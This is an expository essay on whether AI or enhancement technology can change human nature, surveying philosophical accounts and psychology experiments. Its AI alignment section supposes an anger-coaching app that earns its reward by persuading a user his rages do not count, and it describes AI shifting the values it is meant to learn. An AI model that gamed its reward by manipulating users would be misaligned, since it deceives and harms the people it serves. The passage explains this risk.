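# Can AI Change Human Nature, and Should Human Flaws Be Removed?

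## The question and the distinctions it needs

People use the phrase "human nature" to mean what humans are like, why they are that way, or what they ought to become. Philosophers have disagreed since ancient Greece about what it contains, and some now deny that it exists. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, advise and keep people company may change the people who use them, and drugs, implants and genetic techniques may let people change themselves on purpose. Some of the traits they might remove, such as cruelty, have few defenders.

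In May 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a Free Press essay that AI will change what it is to be human. The philosopher Marianne Janack replied in November 2026 that AI will not change human nature.

Balwit argues partly from personal experience. *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Balwit recalling the pride of writing 2,000 words of memos and talking points an hour. Anthropic's model Claude made that skill obsolete. In 2025 Balwit still wrote better than the models, but far more slowly, and expected their quality to catch up too. Balwit also sometimes took hard questions to the model instead of to a partner whose brilliance was a large part of the attraction.

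In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) applies the ship of Theseus to whole societies. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The ship of Theseus is the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, and in Cowen's case the planks are institutions. Cowen expects people to rebuild nearly all of them, from think tanks to film studios to governments, in more than a year or two but less than the 40 years the United States took to distribute electricity well. Cowen also expects knowing things to earn less esteem, and looks, charisma and turning up in person to earn more. In Cowen's view, perhaps two-thirds of the well-schooled professionals who now prosper by following the rules will lose their place within 20 to 25 years.

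These are large changes, but most of them leave human motives unchanged. The forecast even depends on people continuing to want status and to care whether a song or a work of philosophy came from a human being. Cowen thinks that a life with more attention to appearance and less to books would resemble how most people have lived through history. Someone could accept every prediction in the talk and still agree with Janack.

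Whether the two sides contradict each other therefore depends on what each means by "human nature". Neil Roughley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, separates a biologist's question, what humans are like to an observer, from a participant's question, what it is like to live a human life. Answers to the participant's question tend to name capacities that shape everything else people do, such as language or the ability to act on reasons. Balwit lost an advantage in writing speed but kept the ability to act on reasons, so on this reading the story is no evidence against Janack. If human nature instead means ordinary human skills, habits and attachments, the story is a small piece of evidence that it is already changing. Roughley also describes an older, narrower usage, in which human nature is whatever remains after subtracting culture and upbringing. Habits people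 pick up from AI would then count as culture, and AI could change human nature only by altering or removing something already there.

Mint's *AI versus German philosophers* describes another reading, from the philosopher Rüdiger Safranski. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that science had dealt three blows to human pride: Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans and apes share ancestors, and Freud himself argued that the unconscious controls the mind. Safranski adds a fourth, that machines will outdo people in many or all intellectual tasks, and concludes that people were wrong to think intelligence made them special. He thinks they are special because of spirit (*Geist*), the inner life that AI lacks. If that is right, AI is changing what people believe about themselves but not what they are. People can easily mistake one change for the other,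 especially in themselves. Balwit writes of losing something that used to make her "feel uniquely valuable", which could describe either.

### Four questions

The dispute involves at least four questions, and an answer to one rarely settles another.

Calling a trait of human nature fixed could mean that every known society has had it, or that nothing could ever change it. Evidence for the first claim gives only limited support to the second. For example, infant mortality was high throughout recorded history until better sanitation and medicine reduced it.

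Even if some human trait could change, AI might be the wrong tool for changing it. Talking to a chatbot will not change the limits that genes set on lifespan, but a few weeks of it may change a person's opinions or manners.

Another question is whether a changed person remains the same person. This question is about individuals, and it comes up even when nobody thinks human nature is at stake. For example, if a stroke transforms a woman's character, her family may wonder whether she is still the person they knew.

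Whether a change to human nature would be good is a separate question from whether it would be permissible. A drug that made someone kinder might do only good, but it would still be wrong to give it to them without their knowledge. Facts about human nature do not settle either question alone. A person can believe that envy is permanent and still regret it, or believe that science could end ageing and hope that it never does. Moseley and Juengst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), note that moral philosophers since David Hume have distrusted arguments that move directly from how humans are to how they ought to be. They add that not every part of human nature is worth preserving.

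All four questions also change with scale. Balwit describes one life and Cowen describes countries, and individuals and populations can change independently. In evolutionary biology, populations evolve rather than individual organisms. If quick temper were partly heritable and quick-tempered people had fewer children for many generations, the average level of quick temper would fall even if no individual ever calmed down. Conversely, one person can change completely with no measurable effect on the species. Scale also matters to the ethics. A single student who takes a stimulant before a competitive exam may gain an advantage, but if every student takes it, the advantage largely disappears and the side effects remain.

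### Flaws and limits

A flaw is a trait that is bad by some standard, such as cruelty or weakness of will. Smokers show weakness of will when they decide to quit, still think the decision was right, and light a cigarette anyway. A limit is a bound on what humans can do or be, and it need not be a fault in anyone. Even people who behave faultlessly die and have finite memories.

The words "by some standard" matter because the same trait can help in one setting and do harm in another. Moseley and Juengst give the example of faster reflexes, which might save a military pilot in combat but cause a commercial pilot to make more errors. Similarly, they point out that an intervention that made someone more likely to tell the truth would do so even when a lie was the more virtuous choice. People also disagree about whether human limits are worth keeping. Some critics of enhancement hold that the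 struggle with suffering, ageing and death is central to what makes human life valuable. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to take humans beyond their present condition, see far less reason to keep such limits.

Forgetting is hard to classify. Someone who forgets a promise has failed, and someone who forgets promises because they never cared about them has a flaw. But much forgetting comes from finite memory, a limit that careful and careless people share. Forgetting is also useful. It dulls grief and old insults, and it can help a marriage survive a quarrel whose details neither partner now remembers. A device that gave its owner perfect recall would prevent forgotten promises but also keep old insults from fading, and people who weigh those effects differently will disagree about whether it had corrected a flaw.

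### Ways of changing a person

Suppose a man named Daniel has a violent temper. He breaks furniture, frightens his children and has once hit a colleague. Then, over the course of a year, the rages stop.

It matters how they stopped. Perhaps his wife threatened to leave, he saw a therapist, or he got into the habit of talking to a chatbot late at night. These are cases of influence, in which interaction changed his beliefs, values or habits and nobody altered his body directly. Or perhaps he took a drug, or a surgeon put electrodes in his brain. These are cases of modification, a deliberate change to a person's traits by genes, drugs, devices or a system that intervenes in thought.

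Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer distinguish direct from indirect interventions by how they work, a distinction that *Personal Identity Theory*, a bioethics chapter from Cambridge University Press, takes up. A direct intervention, such as deep brain stimulation, acts on the brain to change how someone thinks, while psychotherapy, an indirect one, changes the brain by changing how someone thinks. Because conversation also changes the brain, a change in Daniel's brain would not show which kind of intervention he had. Whether anyone intended the change is a separate question. Daniel's therapist means to change him, but a chatbot that he uses for work emails, and that always answers calmly, might change him without anyone having planned it.

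Some cases are hard to classify. An earpiece that detected Daniel's rising anger and spoke a calming sentence at the right moment would use only words. But it would also deliberately intervene in his thinking as it happened, many times a day, which makes it more like the electrodes than the therapist.

Doctors and insurers also distinguish treatment from enhancement. Treatment restores or sustains health, while enhancement, in the usual sense, is a biomedical intervention that improves someone beyond what health requires. The same technology can do either. Modafinil treats narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, but healthy students also take it to stay awake and concentrate. If Daniel's rages began with a head injury, a drug that stops them looks like treatment. If he has no disorder and has always been like this, the same dose of the same drug looks like enhancement, specifically moral enhancement,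 which aims to give people better motives or better moral judgment. Impulsive aggression is one of the moral failings that the philosopher Thomas Douglas used as examples when he discussed the ethics of moral enhancement in 2008. A strong aversion to certain racial groups was another.

The line is hard to maintain in practice. Vaccines can raise resistance to disease above the normal level, yet almost everyone considers them proper medicine. New diagnoses are also easy to create, as Moseley and Juengst observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so a doctor who wanted to help Daniel could probably diagnose him with an illness. Allen Buchanan avoids the problem by defining enhancement as any deliberate intervention that aims to improve a human capacity or create a new one. By this definition, school, athletic training and Daniel's therapy all count as enhancement.

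### The same man, the same self, the same species

After the rages stop, Daniel's friends say that he is a different person. Eric Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, points out that people who say this assume that one individual existed both before and after the change. Being one and the same individual at two times is called numerical identity. Because Daniel is the same individual in this sense, the colleague he hit can still demand an apology from him. Philosophers disagree about whether numerical identity consists in a continuing psychology, a continuing body or something else.

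The friends' observation concerns narrative identity, the traits, commitments and life story by which a person understands who they are. How much Daniel's has changed depends on what part his temper played in it. If he thought of himself as a man nobody dares to cross, he has lost something he had organised his life around. If the rages always felt like an intrusion, their absence may disturb his sense of himself very little.

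Membership of the human species is a separate matter, which in biology depends chiefly on descent. Daniel belongs because his parents did, and no change of temper can alter that. Moseley and Juengst warn that arguments about enhancement often shift from this biological sense of "human" to a moral one, in which a human is a member of the moral community, with rights, duties and a claim to respect. Daniel was human in both senses even on his worst day, so when his daughter praises him by saying he has become more human, she must mean something else.

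### AI alignment and value learning

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, and not something that merely resembles it. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, the system produces outputs, a scoring method grades them, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is usually a stand-in for what people care about.

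Suppose a company trains an anger-coaching app by rewarding it when users report fewer outbursts. The app could earn that reward by helping Daniel control himself, or by persuading him that shouting at his children was justified and did not count as an outburst. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) separates defining a system's purpose from building the system and from checking that it works as specified. The company might build its app competently, confirm that reported outbursts fell, and still have given it the wrong purpose.

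Value learning is one response. Designers leave the goal partly open and build the AI to learn what humans value and act on that, using evidence such as what people choose, what they say and when they correct the system. Such an app might notice that Daniel apologises after every rage and sits up late mending the chair he broke, and infer that he wants to be calm. But he also tells friends that people respect a man who shouts. The evidence conflicts, as it does for most people, so the app needs a way to decide which parts of it reveal what Daniel really values.

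The app also talks to Daniel every night, so it influences the values it is trying to learn. If he ends the year convinced that shouting is healthy, an app that infers his values from his words and behaviour will conclude that he wants no further help, even if he came to believe this by talking to the app. This is the changing-target problem, in which an AI instructed to serve human values can also change them.

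## Whether anything in human nature is fixed

An app that altered what Daniel valued would have changed Daniel, but whether it could also change human nature depends on what human nature is. Philosophers use the phrase "human nature" for such different purposes that they can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the answer.

### Five jobs for one phrase

Roughley's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five of these jobs. The simplest is to mark the contrast with culture described earlier. Another is to explain development. Aristotle thought that an acorn contains the principle of its own growth into an oak, and that a human infant has something similar. The phrase "human nature" can also name the goal of that growth, the mature form. It can set a norm that people ought to reach that form. Finally, it can classify, by picking out the property that makes an organism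 human.

Aristotle could combine explanation, goal and norm because he believed living things have built-in ends. Without that belief, explaining a trait does not make it a goal or a norm. A gene might help explain why a child grows up quick to anger, but that would not make anger the purpose of childhood or a standard for adults.

Classification probably joined the list later, through medieval misreadings of Aristotle. In his biology, Aristotle distinguishes humans by many traits rather than a single defining one. These include speech, upright posture, blinking, hair on both eyelids and fleshy buttocks. He is traditionally credited with the slogan that man is a rational animal, but he counted slaves as human while denying that they could deliberate.

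Suppose doctors treat a baby named Hannah so that she will never feel envy. When her brother gets a better bicycle, she may want one too or complain that it is unfair, but his good luck never hurts her. Fifty years later, nearly every child receives the same treatment. People might ask whether Hannah is human, whether human nature has changed, and whether the change is a loss or a correction. The answers depend on how people use the term "human nature."

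### Why descent replaced essences

In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosophers David Hull and Elliott Sober and the biologist Michael Ghiselin attacked the idea that species have essences. *Recent Work on Human Nature* (Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer, 2014) follows Sober in describing a human essence as a characteristic that all humans have, that only humans have, and that explains why they are the way they are. The model comes from chemistry, where every gold atom has 79 protons, no other kind of atom does, and the number helps explain why gold is yellow.

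The objection begins with the fact that natural selection works on inherited differences. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction keep supplying new ones, so even if every living human shared some trait, a later generation might not. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, quotes Hull's conclusion that traits both universal in a species and unique to it are "temporary, contingent and relatively rare".

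Therefore, no inner trait is necessary for being human. Some people have no legs, some lack an internal organ, and some never acquire language, and all of them are human. No single gene defines being human either, because none is found in all humans and only in humans.

Finding a trait that is sufficient to make something human is also difficult, because related species inherit many of the same genes and unrelated species often evolve similar features separately. Language, or a sense of oneself as a moral agent, may distinguish humans from everything else on Earth, but beings elsewhere could have these traits too. Nor are the traits necessary for being human, since newborn babies lack them.

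The remaining candidate for what makes someone human is descent. A species exists only as a continuous line of parents and offspring, whereas gold can form wherever conditions allow, whether or not any existed before. Samuels (2012), in *Science and Human Nature*, imagines an atom-for-atom duplicate of Barack Obama on a distant planet, unrelated to anyone on Earth. The duplicate would have to be human if an inner essence made things human, but he is not human if descent does. Hull allowed one exception to ordinary parentage, in which an organism built by scientists could join the species by having offspring with humans.

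Hannah is therefore human because her parents were, whether or not she feels envy. Treating nearly everyone would not end the species either. The species would end only if the human lineage died out or split, for example because treated and untreated people stopped having children together for a very long time.

Ghiselin concluded that human nature is a superstition. Hull was also suspicious of the idea, and doubted that people must be essentially the same to have rights. But the biology shows only that no inner trait defines membership of the species. To conclude that humans have no nature, Hull and Ghiselin must also assume that a nature is a defining essence. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people often call lions aggressive by nature without meaning that a placid lion wouldn't be a lion.

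A few philosophers, including Michael Devitt and Stephen Boulter, still defend essences. They argue that humans resemble one another so closely that they must share some inner cause. Kronfeldner and colleagues answer that common ancestry explains the resemblance, as it does in a family, where no single feature has to appear in every member. That seems right, so we don't need an essence to explain the resemblance.

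Others, including John Dupré and Tim Lewens, have suggested dropping the phrase "human nature". Some of them add that people have used it to brand those with unusual traits as less human. Kronfeldner and colleagues think dropping it goes too far, because psychologists, economists and anthropologists need to generalise about humans. Generalising doesn't strictly require the phrase, but there is little reason to give it up if a harmless meaning is available.

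### Common traits

Machery accepts the biological argument and defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Examples include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, fear at an unexpected noise, and care of children by both parents. Under this definition, nobody needs these traits to be human, other animals may have them too, and nothing is wrong with a person who lacks them. Describing human nature is much like describing a bird species in a field guide.

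Machery counts a common trait as part of human nature only if it has an evolutionary history of its own, as a modification of some older trait. Human shame probably qualifies, because it seems to have developed from an emotion in the last common ancestor of humans and the great apes. The belief that water is wet does not qualify, even though almost everyone holds it, because people learn it by touching water. They need an evolved sense of touch to form the belief, but the belief itself is not a modification of an older trait.

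If envy has a history like that of shame, it is now part of human nature. Treating Hannah does not change that, because almost everyone else still feels envy. Once nearly everyone has had the treatment, envy is no longer part of human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machery later gave a real example of such a change: dark skin stopped being part of human nature 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour became varied.

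If doctors had to treat each new generation for envy, people would lack it because of medicine rather than evolution. Under Machery's definition, human nature would then lose envy and gain no trait in its place. Heritable embryo editing would be harder to classify. Biologists usually define evolution as change in a population's inherited make-up, and Machery does not limit which evolutionary processes count, so freedom from envy might become part of human nature. In either case, his definition cannot show that the change is a loss or a correction, because he denies that human nature sets any norm.

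The main objection is to the requirement that a trait be common. Ramsey raised an early version of it in *Human Nature in a Post-Essentialist World*, arguing that the requirement excludes traits that are characteristic of humans but that most humans don't have. For example, only a minority of people go through menopause, but it is one of the more unusual traits of the species because very few other mammals do. Similarly, a description of an ant species that included only the traits most of the ants share would leave out the queen.

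Machery defends the rule on practical grounds. Personality psychologists and anthropologists already study differences between people, so a term for the similarities is useful. In a note, he admits that he is strongly attracted to the alternative, which would also include evolved differences. The rule is best understood as a choice of emphasis, and someone with other interests could reasonably choose differently.

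Separating evolution from learning is a more serious problem. Many adults can digest milk because a genetic change spread among peoples who kept herds. The custom of drinking milk gave the gene its advantage, and the gene made the custom easier to keep up, so crediting either one alone would be arbitrary. Machery's test still works for clear cases such as the belief about water, but many disputed traits, including envy, may be more like milk drinking.

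### The machinery behind the traits

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby claim more boldly that human nature is fixed. They hold that nearly all humans share a set of specialised mental "organs", built by programmes in human DNA that natural selection had shaped by the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. On this view, different cultures are surface variations on the same design.

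Critics reply that selection can maintain several psychological types within one population, and that nobody has shown that human minds stopped evolving in the Pleistocene. There is better evidence that some features of the body are fixed. The gene networks that lay out basic organs are very hard to change, but the hardest to change are also the oldest, and humans share them with many other animals. So the most fixed features, such as having two eyes, tend to be the least distinctively human.

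Samuels more modestly proposes that human nature consists of the mechanisms that produce typical human thought and behaviour. They range from the growth of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, to memory, vision and ways of learning that depend on other people. The idea draws on Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, in which some properties, such as those of a storm, keep occurring together because underlying processes cause them to. Samuels calls the processes that explain this pattern a causal essence. Unlike the essences Hull attacked, it can be absent from some members of the kind.

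On this account, Hannah is an unusual human and human nature has not changed. If nearly everyone were like her, the result would depend on how the treatment worked. It might block a painful feeling but leave intact the processes by which people compare themselves with others. Most of the underlying mechanisms would then survive, with one of their effects suppressed. If the treatment instead removed the comparing, human nature would have lost one of its mechanisms, and other things that rely on comparison, perhaps including admiration, might disappear too. That would be a practical reason for caution. Samuels deliberately leaves moral questions aside, so the account alone would not show that the change was a loss.

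Kronfeldner and colleagues report the objection that accounts like Boyd's explain why members of a species are alike, but not why species also contain stable differences, such as those between the sexes. In a note, Samuels says that he sees no serious problem with including these differences and leaves them out for simplicity. He doesn't show how to include them, but his claim is believable, since a single developmental process can produce different results in response to different signals.

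It is harder to know which patterns are typical. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Samuels points out that susceptibility to the illusion is quite sensitive to the environment in which a person grows up, although psychologists had widely assumed that it reflected a bias built into human vision.

### The whole developmental system

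In *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, Stotz and Griffiths count that sensitivity to environment as part of human nature. They think the everyday idea of human nature conflates three properties: being hard to change, being typical of the species and being there for a purpose. A trait can have any one of these without the others. They compare this with the everyday idea of heat. How hot an object feels depends on its temperature, how much heat it contains and how well it conducts heat, and physicists made progress by separating the three.

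Stotz and Griffiths identify human nature with human development. They explain human lives by a whole system of resources that each generation passes to the next. The system includes genes and the chemical mechanisms that regulate them. It also includes a developmental niche, made up of parents, other people, languages, tools and anything else outside the body that a growing human reliably depends on.

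Human infancy is the best argument for looking outside the body for human nature. A newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size and keeps growing at the same rate as in the womb for the first year. Much of the brain therefore develops while the baby is watching faces and hearing speech. Stotz and Griffiths suggest imagining someone who tries to discover the real nature of an ant by removing the nest's influence on the developing egg. That person would end up with a dead ant, or one from which they could learn nothing about ants.

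Kronfeldner and colleagues object that including everything involved in development makes human nature an essence "of gigantic proportions", and they doubt that such a broad concept can help scientists explain anything in particular. Stotz and Griffiths reply that development is complicated, and that a broad definition does not force anyone to study everything at once. Biologists can study how two proteins interact without first understanding every protein in the body.

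The system also has a boundary, since a resource belongs to it only if evolutionary history explains how human development came to interact with it. Human lives are not infinitely flexible either, because many outcomes cannot be reached from a given starting point. These limits are a good answer to the charge of uselessness, but a weaker one to Kim Sterelny, who suspects on similar grounds that scientists could study all of this without using the words "human nature".

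On this account, human nature is the whole pattern of similarities and differences between people, so a child without envy is an ordinary possibility. Hannah is one more case in that pattern. Once nearly everyone has had the treatment, the pattern has changed. What explains the pattern may have changed too, if each generation reliably passes the treatment on and human development comes to depend on it. But Stotz and Griffiths do not treat any human outcome as unnatural, so their account also gives no grounds for calling the change a loss or a correction.

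### Patterns across possible lives

Ramsey focuses on the connections between traits rather than on the traits themselves. He defines human nature as the ways traits cluster together across the possible life histories of everyone now alive. A life history is the sequence of traits a person shows from beginning to end, and "trait" is broad enough to include being poisoned or learning to drive. Possible life histories include lives that people now alive could have led in other circumstances, so the link between swallowing cyanide and dying is part of human nature even when nobody swallows any.

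Two quantities describe each connection. Pervasiveness, *p*, is the proportion of life histories that contain the earlier trait. Robustness, *r*, is how strongly the later trait is associated with the earlier one, measured most simply as the probability of the later trait given the earlier one. In an invented example, 80% of life histories include a childhood with siblings, and 70% of those include envy of a sibling, so *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.7. If the earlier trait is instead a childhood with siblings and a parent who openly has a favourite, *p* might fall to 0.1 and *r* rise to 0.95. Adding detail to the earlier trait usually raises *r* and lowers *p*.

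Hannah's case then depends on how the doctors treated her. Ramsey lets circumstances vary across a person's possible lives but holds genes constant, because otherwise, he says, enough changes could turn "an American into an aardvark". If the treatment is a drug, many people now alive could have taken it as babies had it been available, so the link between taking it and growing up without envy is arguably already part of human nature. Giving the drug to nearly everyone would bring about a kind of life that was already possible. If the doctors instead edit embryos, they create people whose possible lives contain little or no envy, and human nature changes as those people replace earlier generations.

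Machery and Kronfeldner both object that this account is too permissive. Every trait a person could have occurs in some possible life, so saying that a trait belongs to human nature is uninformative. The reply is that the account describes which traits occur together, rather than sorting traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. This is informative because traits are not distributed at random. The reply succeeds, but critics could press a remaining difficulty harder. A proportion of possible lives is well defined only if someone decides how to count those lives, and there is no obvious way to do so.

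Ramsey does not offer a norm, but he thinks his account has moral implications. If envy often leads to spite, people who dislike spite have a reason to remove envy, but if it also often leads to hard work, they have a reason to hesitate. People can use these connections to predict what a change would bring about, but they must still decide whether they want it.

### Flourishing as a standard

The neo-Aristotelians Philippa Foot, Rosalind Hursthouse and Martha Nussbaum want to use human nature to help make that decision. They revive Aristotle's argument from function. Its first premise is that if something has a characteristic function, a good thing of that kind performs that function well; for example, a good eye sees well. Its second premise is that the characteristic function of a human being is to live by reason. The conclusion is that a good human life centrally involves living by reason.

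The second premise conflicts with evolutionary biology, which has no place for a form that members of a species are supposed to reach. Hursthouse replies that other life sciences, such as botany and zoology, do include judgements of this kind. People who study animal behaviour judge animals to be defective or flourishing, and ethics concerns humans as they are now, give or take a few thousand years. Michael Thompson, another defender, points out that "the domestic cat has four legs" remains true when a cat loses a leg, because such statements describe a form of life and are not statistics about its members. Nussbaum openly builds ethical judgement into the concept of human nature from the start.

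Foot holds that calling a person morally good is the same kind of judgement as calling a plant or an animal a sound example of its species. Hursthouse develops this view, arguing that social animals do well when their characteristics serve four ends: their own survival, the continuation of their species, their characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of their group. Humans also act on reasons, and in her view they do well when they act on good reasons without undermining those ends.

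By this standard, what envy does matters much more than how common it is. If it mainly causes pain and sets people against each other, Hannah's treatment corrects a defect, even though almost everyone had it. If it alerts people to what they lack and helps them resist unfair treatment, she has lost something useful. The same reasoning applies to a population, although removing envy from a whole society could affect the group in ways that removing it from one girl does not. Hursthouse ties the standard to humans as they are over a few thousand years, so a lasting change in people could also change the standard itself by altering what it means for them to flourish.

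Nussbaum would consult a list of central human capacities, which includes play, humour, autonomy and practical reason. None of these obviously requires envy, so Hannah can live a good and fully human life without it. The list can also exclude some members of the species, because Nussbaum holds that having human parents is enough to belong to the species but not enough to live a human life in this evaluative sense.

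James Lenman doubts that judgements about healthy plants have the authority that morality needs. A weed can be an excellent weed without giving anyone a reason to help it grow. Hursthouse's appeal to reasons partly answers this doubt, since people do care about having good reasons, but then her argument seems to rest mostly on those reasons and very little on the species. Nussbaum's version avoids the problem because it starts from ethical values, but for the same reason it cannot use human nature as independent evidence in an argument about values. Whether someone puts envy on the list, for example, will depend on whether they already think it has value, perhaps because it protects equality.

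### What "stable" means and for how long

Kronfeldner and colleagues conclude that no single thing fills all the roles traditionally assigned to human nature, and that different sciences need different concepts of it. Stotz and Griffiths object that "human nature" is used more in public argument than as a scientific term, and that a narrow definition can exclude relevant sciences from that argument. Their worry is reasonable, but it mainly shows that people should say which meaning they are using. The question of what is fixed has a different answer under each meaning.

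| Human nature as | It is stable while | Likely timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | The lineage neither splits nor dies out | About 150,000 years so far, on Roughley's figure |
| Common evolved traits | Most people have the trait because of evolution | Usually thousands of years, but a few generations if medicine intervenes |
| Underlying mechanisms | The mechanisms keep working in most people | Often longer than the species has existed |
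| The developmental system | Each generation rebuilds the same resources | As little as a generation for some parts |
| Patterns across possible lives | The same connections hold among people now alive | As long as it takes new people to replace them |
| A standard of flourishing | The form of life, or the ethical judgement behind it, stays the same | A few thousand years for Hursthouse, and open to revision for Nussbaum |

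Descent is the only thing here that nobody can change in a person who already exists, but it is also the least informative, because we can't tell from it what that person is like. The case for fixed psychological traits is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fully modern human behaviour, including symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting, may have appeared only about 50,000 years ago. If so, most humans during the first two-thirds of the species' history may have lacked mental traits that are widespread today.

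Some philosophers suggest that the ability to act for reasons may be more permanent. Christine Korsgaard argues that people cannot act without taking a view on whether their desires give them reasons. Hannah keeps this ability, since she can still ask whether wanting her brother's bicycle is a reason to take it. On the most radical version of the view, anything that acts for reasons belongs to the same kind as humans do, including aliens and artificial agents, so the kind would survive any change in *Homo sapiens*. But humans might not remain part of it. Sterelny argues that human rationality depends heavily on social support, so people could weaken it without changing any genes.

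Suppose a boy grows up with AI systems that tell him stories, answer his questions, correct his grammar and keep him company when his parents are busy. By the age of ten he confides in them as readily as in his friends. Even if every child came to do this, Machery would still have to exclude the habit from human nature, like the belief that water is wet, because people learn it. The boy's capacity for speech would belong to human nature, along with whatever evolved feelings make him want a confidant. The habit could become part of human nature only if evolution came to explain it, for example because children with an inherited readiness to confide in machines left more descendants over many generations.

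On Stotz and Griffiths's view, a childhood like the boy's can count as part of human nature much sooner. They include the effects of new environments in human diversity, so his life is already part of the pattern that makes up human nature in the descriptive sense. The AI is also part of the system that explains this pattern only if it meets their requirement of an evolutionary history. Children have no such history with software, but they do have one with attentive companions who talk to them. If the relevant resource is an attentive companion, the AI may be a new source of something human development has depended on for a very long time. If the resource is specifically a human caregiver, the AI is a new influence on an old system.

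## What experiments show about flaws, humanness and AI's influence

A boy who grows up confiding in an AI system might form a different idea of what makes people human. He might also become lonelier, more self-satisfied or more trusting than he otherwise would have. Psychologists have studied both how people's ideas of humanness change and how people themselves change, and the two need different evidence.

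In July 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) surveyed American adults and found that 52% expected AI to have a deep and meaningful or even revolutionary impact on human capacities by 2035. A quarter expected essential human traits to change mostly for the worse, 9% mostly for the better, and 41% about equally in both directions. These answers show Americans' hopes and fears about AI, but they are not evidence of its actual effects on people.

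### What people count as human

Haslam, Bain and colleagues (2005) showed in *More human than you* that people understand humanness in two ways. Some traits, such as civility and rationality, seem uniquely human because other animals lack them. Others, such as curiosity and warmth, seem to belong to human nature whether or not animals share them. A dog can be curious and warm, but these traits do seem to separate people from machines.

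Participants treated only the human nature traits as essences of the kind biologists reject, so the result is evidence of how people think about humans, not of what humans are like. Participants also rated themselves above their peers on human nature traits, but not on uniquely human ones, even after the researchers allowed for people's general tendency to flatter themselves. People can do this without contempt for others, since they know their own curiosity and worry from the inside and have to guess at everyone else's. Haslam and colleagues found that part of the gap in ratings came from people crediting themselves with more depth.

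Flaws can belong to human nature in this sense too. Jealousy and impatience are unattractive, but someone who never felt either might seem slightly mechanical. Koval, Laham and colleagues (2012), in *Our flaws are more human than yours*, ran four studies of whose flaws people see this way. In the first, people attributed such flaws more to their own group than to either of two other groups. In the second, participants rated flaws as more a part of human nature when their own group had them, but they made no such distinction for good traits. The third study found the same bias regardless of how undesirable the flaws were, but only when "human" meant part of human nature rather than unique to humans. In the fourth, the bias grew when participants' group identity was threatened.

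Koval and colleagues suggest that people protect their group by treating its failings as "only human". The stronger bias under threat fits that explanation, but these ratings don't show that anyone forgave anything, since a person can think jealousy is part of human nature and still refuse to excuse it. The result is more relevant to debates about which flaws to keep, because people's views on whether a flaw is part of human nature evidently depend partly on whose flaw it is.

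In 2021, Enock and colleagues objected that research of this kind confuses humanness with likeability. Earlier researchers had often represented humanness with pleasant traits, such as warmth and civility. A participant who dislikes immigrants will deny them these traits, and a researcher could mistake that for a belief that immigrants are less human. *Dehumanization after all*, by Vaes, summarises the seven experiments behind the objection. Enock and colleagues balanced good traits with bad ones, arguing that jealousy, arrogance and selfishness are also clearly human. Participants gave the good traits to their own group and the bad ones to the other group, and showed no significant tendency to see the other group as less human.

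Vaes replied with two preregistered studies, which means that the analysis plan was fixed before the data came in. Each had 127 participants living in the UK. They rated the same 60 traits that Enock and colleagues had used, judging how typical each was of UK nationals and of immigrants, how good or bad it was, and how human it was. "Human" meant human as opposed to other species in one study and human as opposed to robots in the other. For each participant, Vaes calculated whether the traits they thought typical of a group were also the ones they thought human, after removing the influence of how good the traits were. The link was stronger for UK nationals than for immigrants. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations in the comparison with other species and 0.28 in the comparison with robots. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ, and psychologists usually call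 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate.)

Dislike cannot explain this, because the participants described immigrants more favourably than UK nationals. The gap was also wider for bad traits than for good ones, as Koval and colleagues would expect. However, the average correlations behind the gap were tiny, between −0.07 and 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was smaller in the comparison with robots, the one that corresponds to human nature in Haslam's sense.

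The two sides also measured different things. Enock and colleagues asked whether people credit another group with fewer human traits, while Vaes asked whether people consider the traits they associate with that group less human. People could see a group's traits as less human without crediting the group with fewer human traits. Vaes's results therefore show that likeability is not the whole explanation, but the objection still applies to any researcher who treats a low score on a few pleasant traits as a denial of someone's humanity.

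### How AI changes the idea of the human

If people judge what belongs to human nature partly by comparison with machines, better machines might change their judgement. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. They first sorted human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think are distinctively human, such as humour, personality and beliefs. In the next study, some participants read an article about advances in AI and others read one about trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human, but did not rate logic or language as less essential.

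Santoro and Monin then considered whether participants had instead been reacting to any nonhuman thing described in human terms, or had guessed what the researchers wanted. In the final study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect. Safranski's appeal to spirit is similar, except that Safranski gave up intelligence, while the participants kept it.

The participants gave their ratings shortly after reading, so the effect may have faded by the next day. They also took part in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such models routinely would react the same way.

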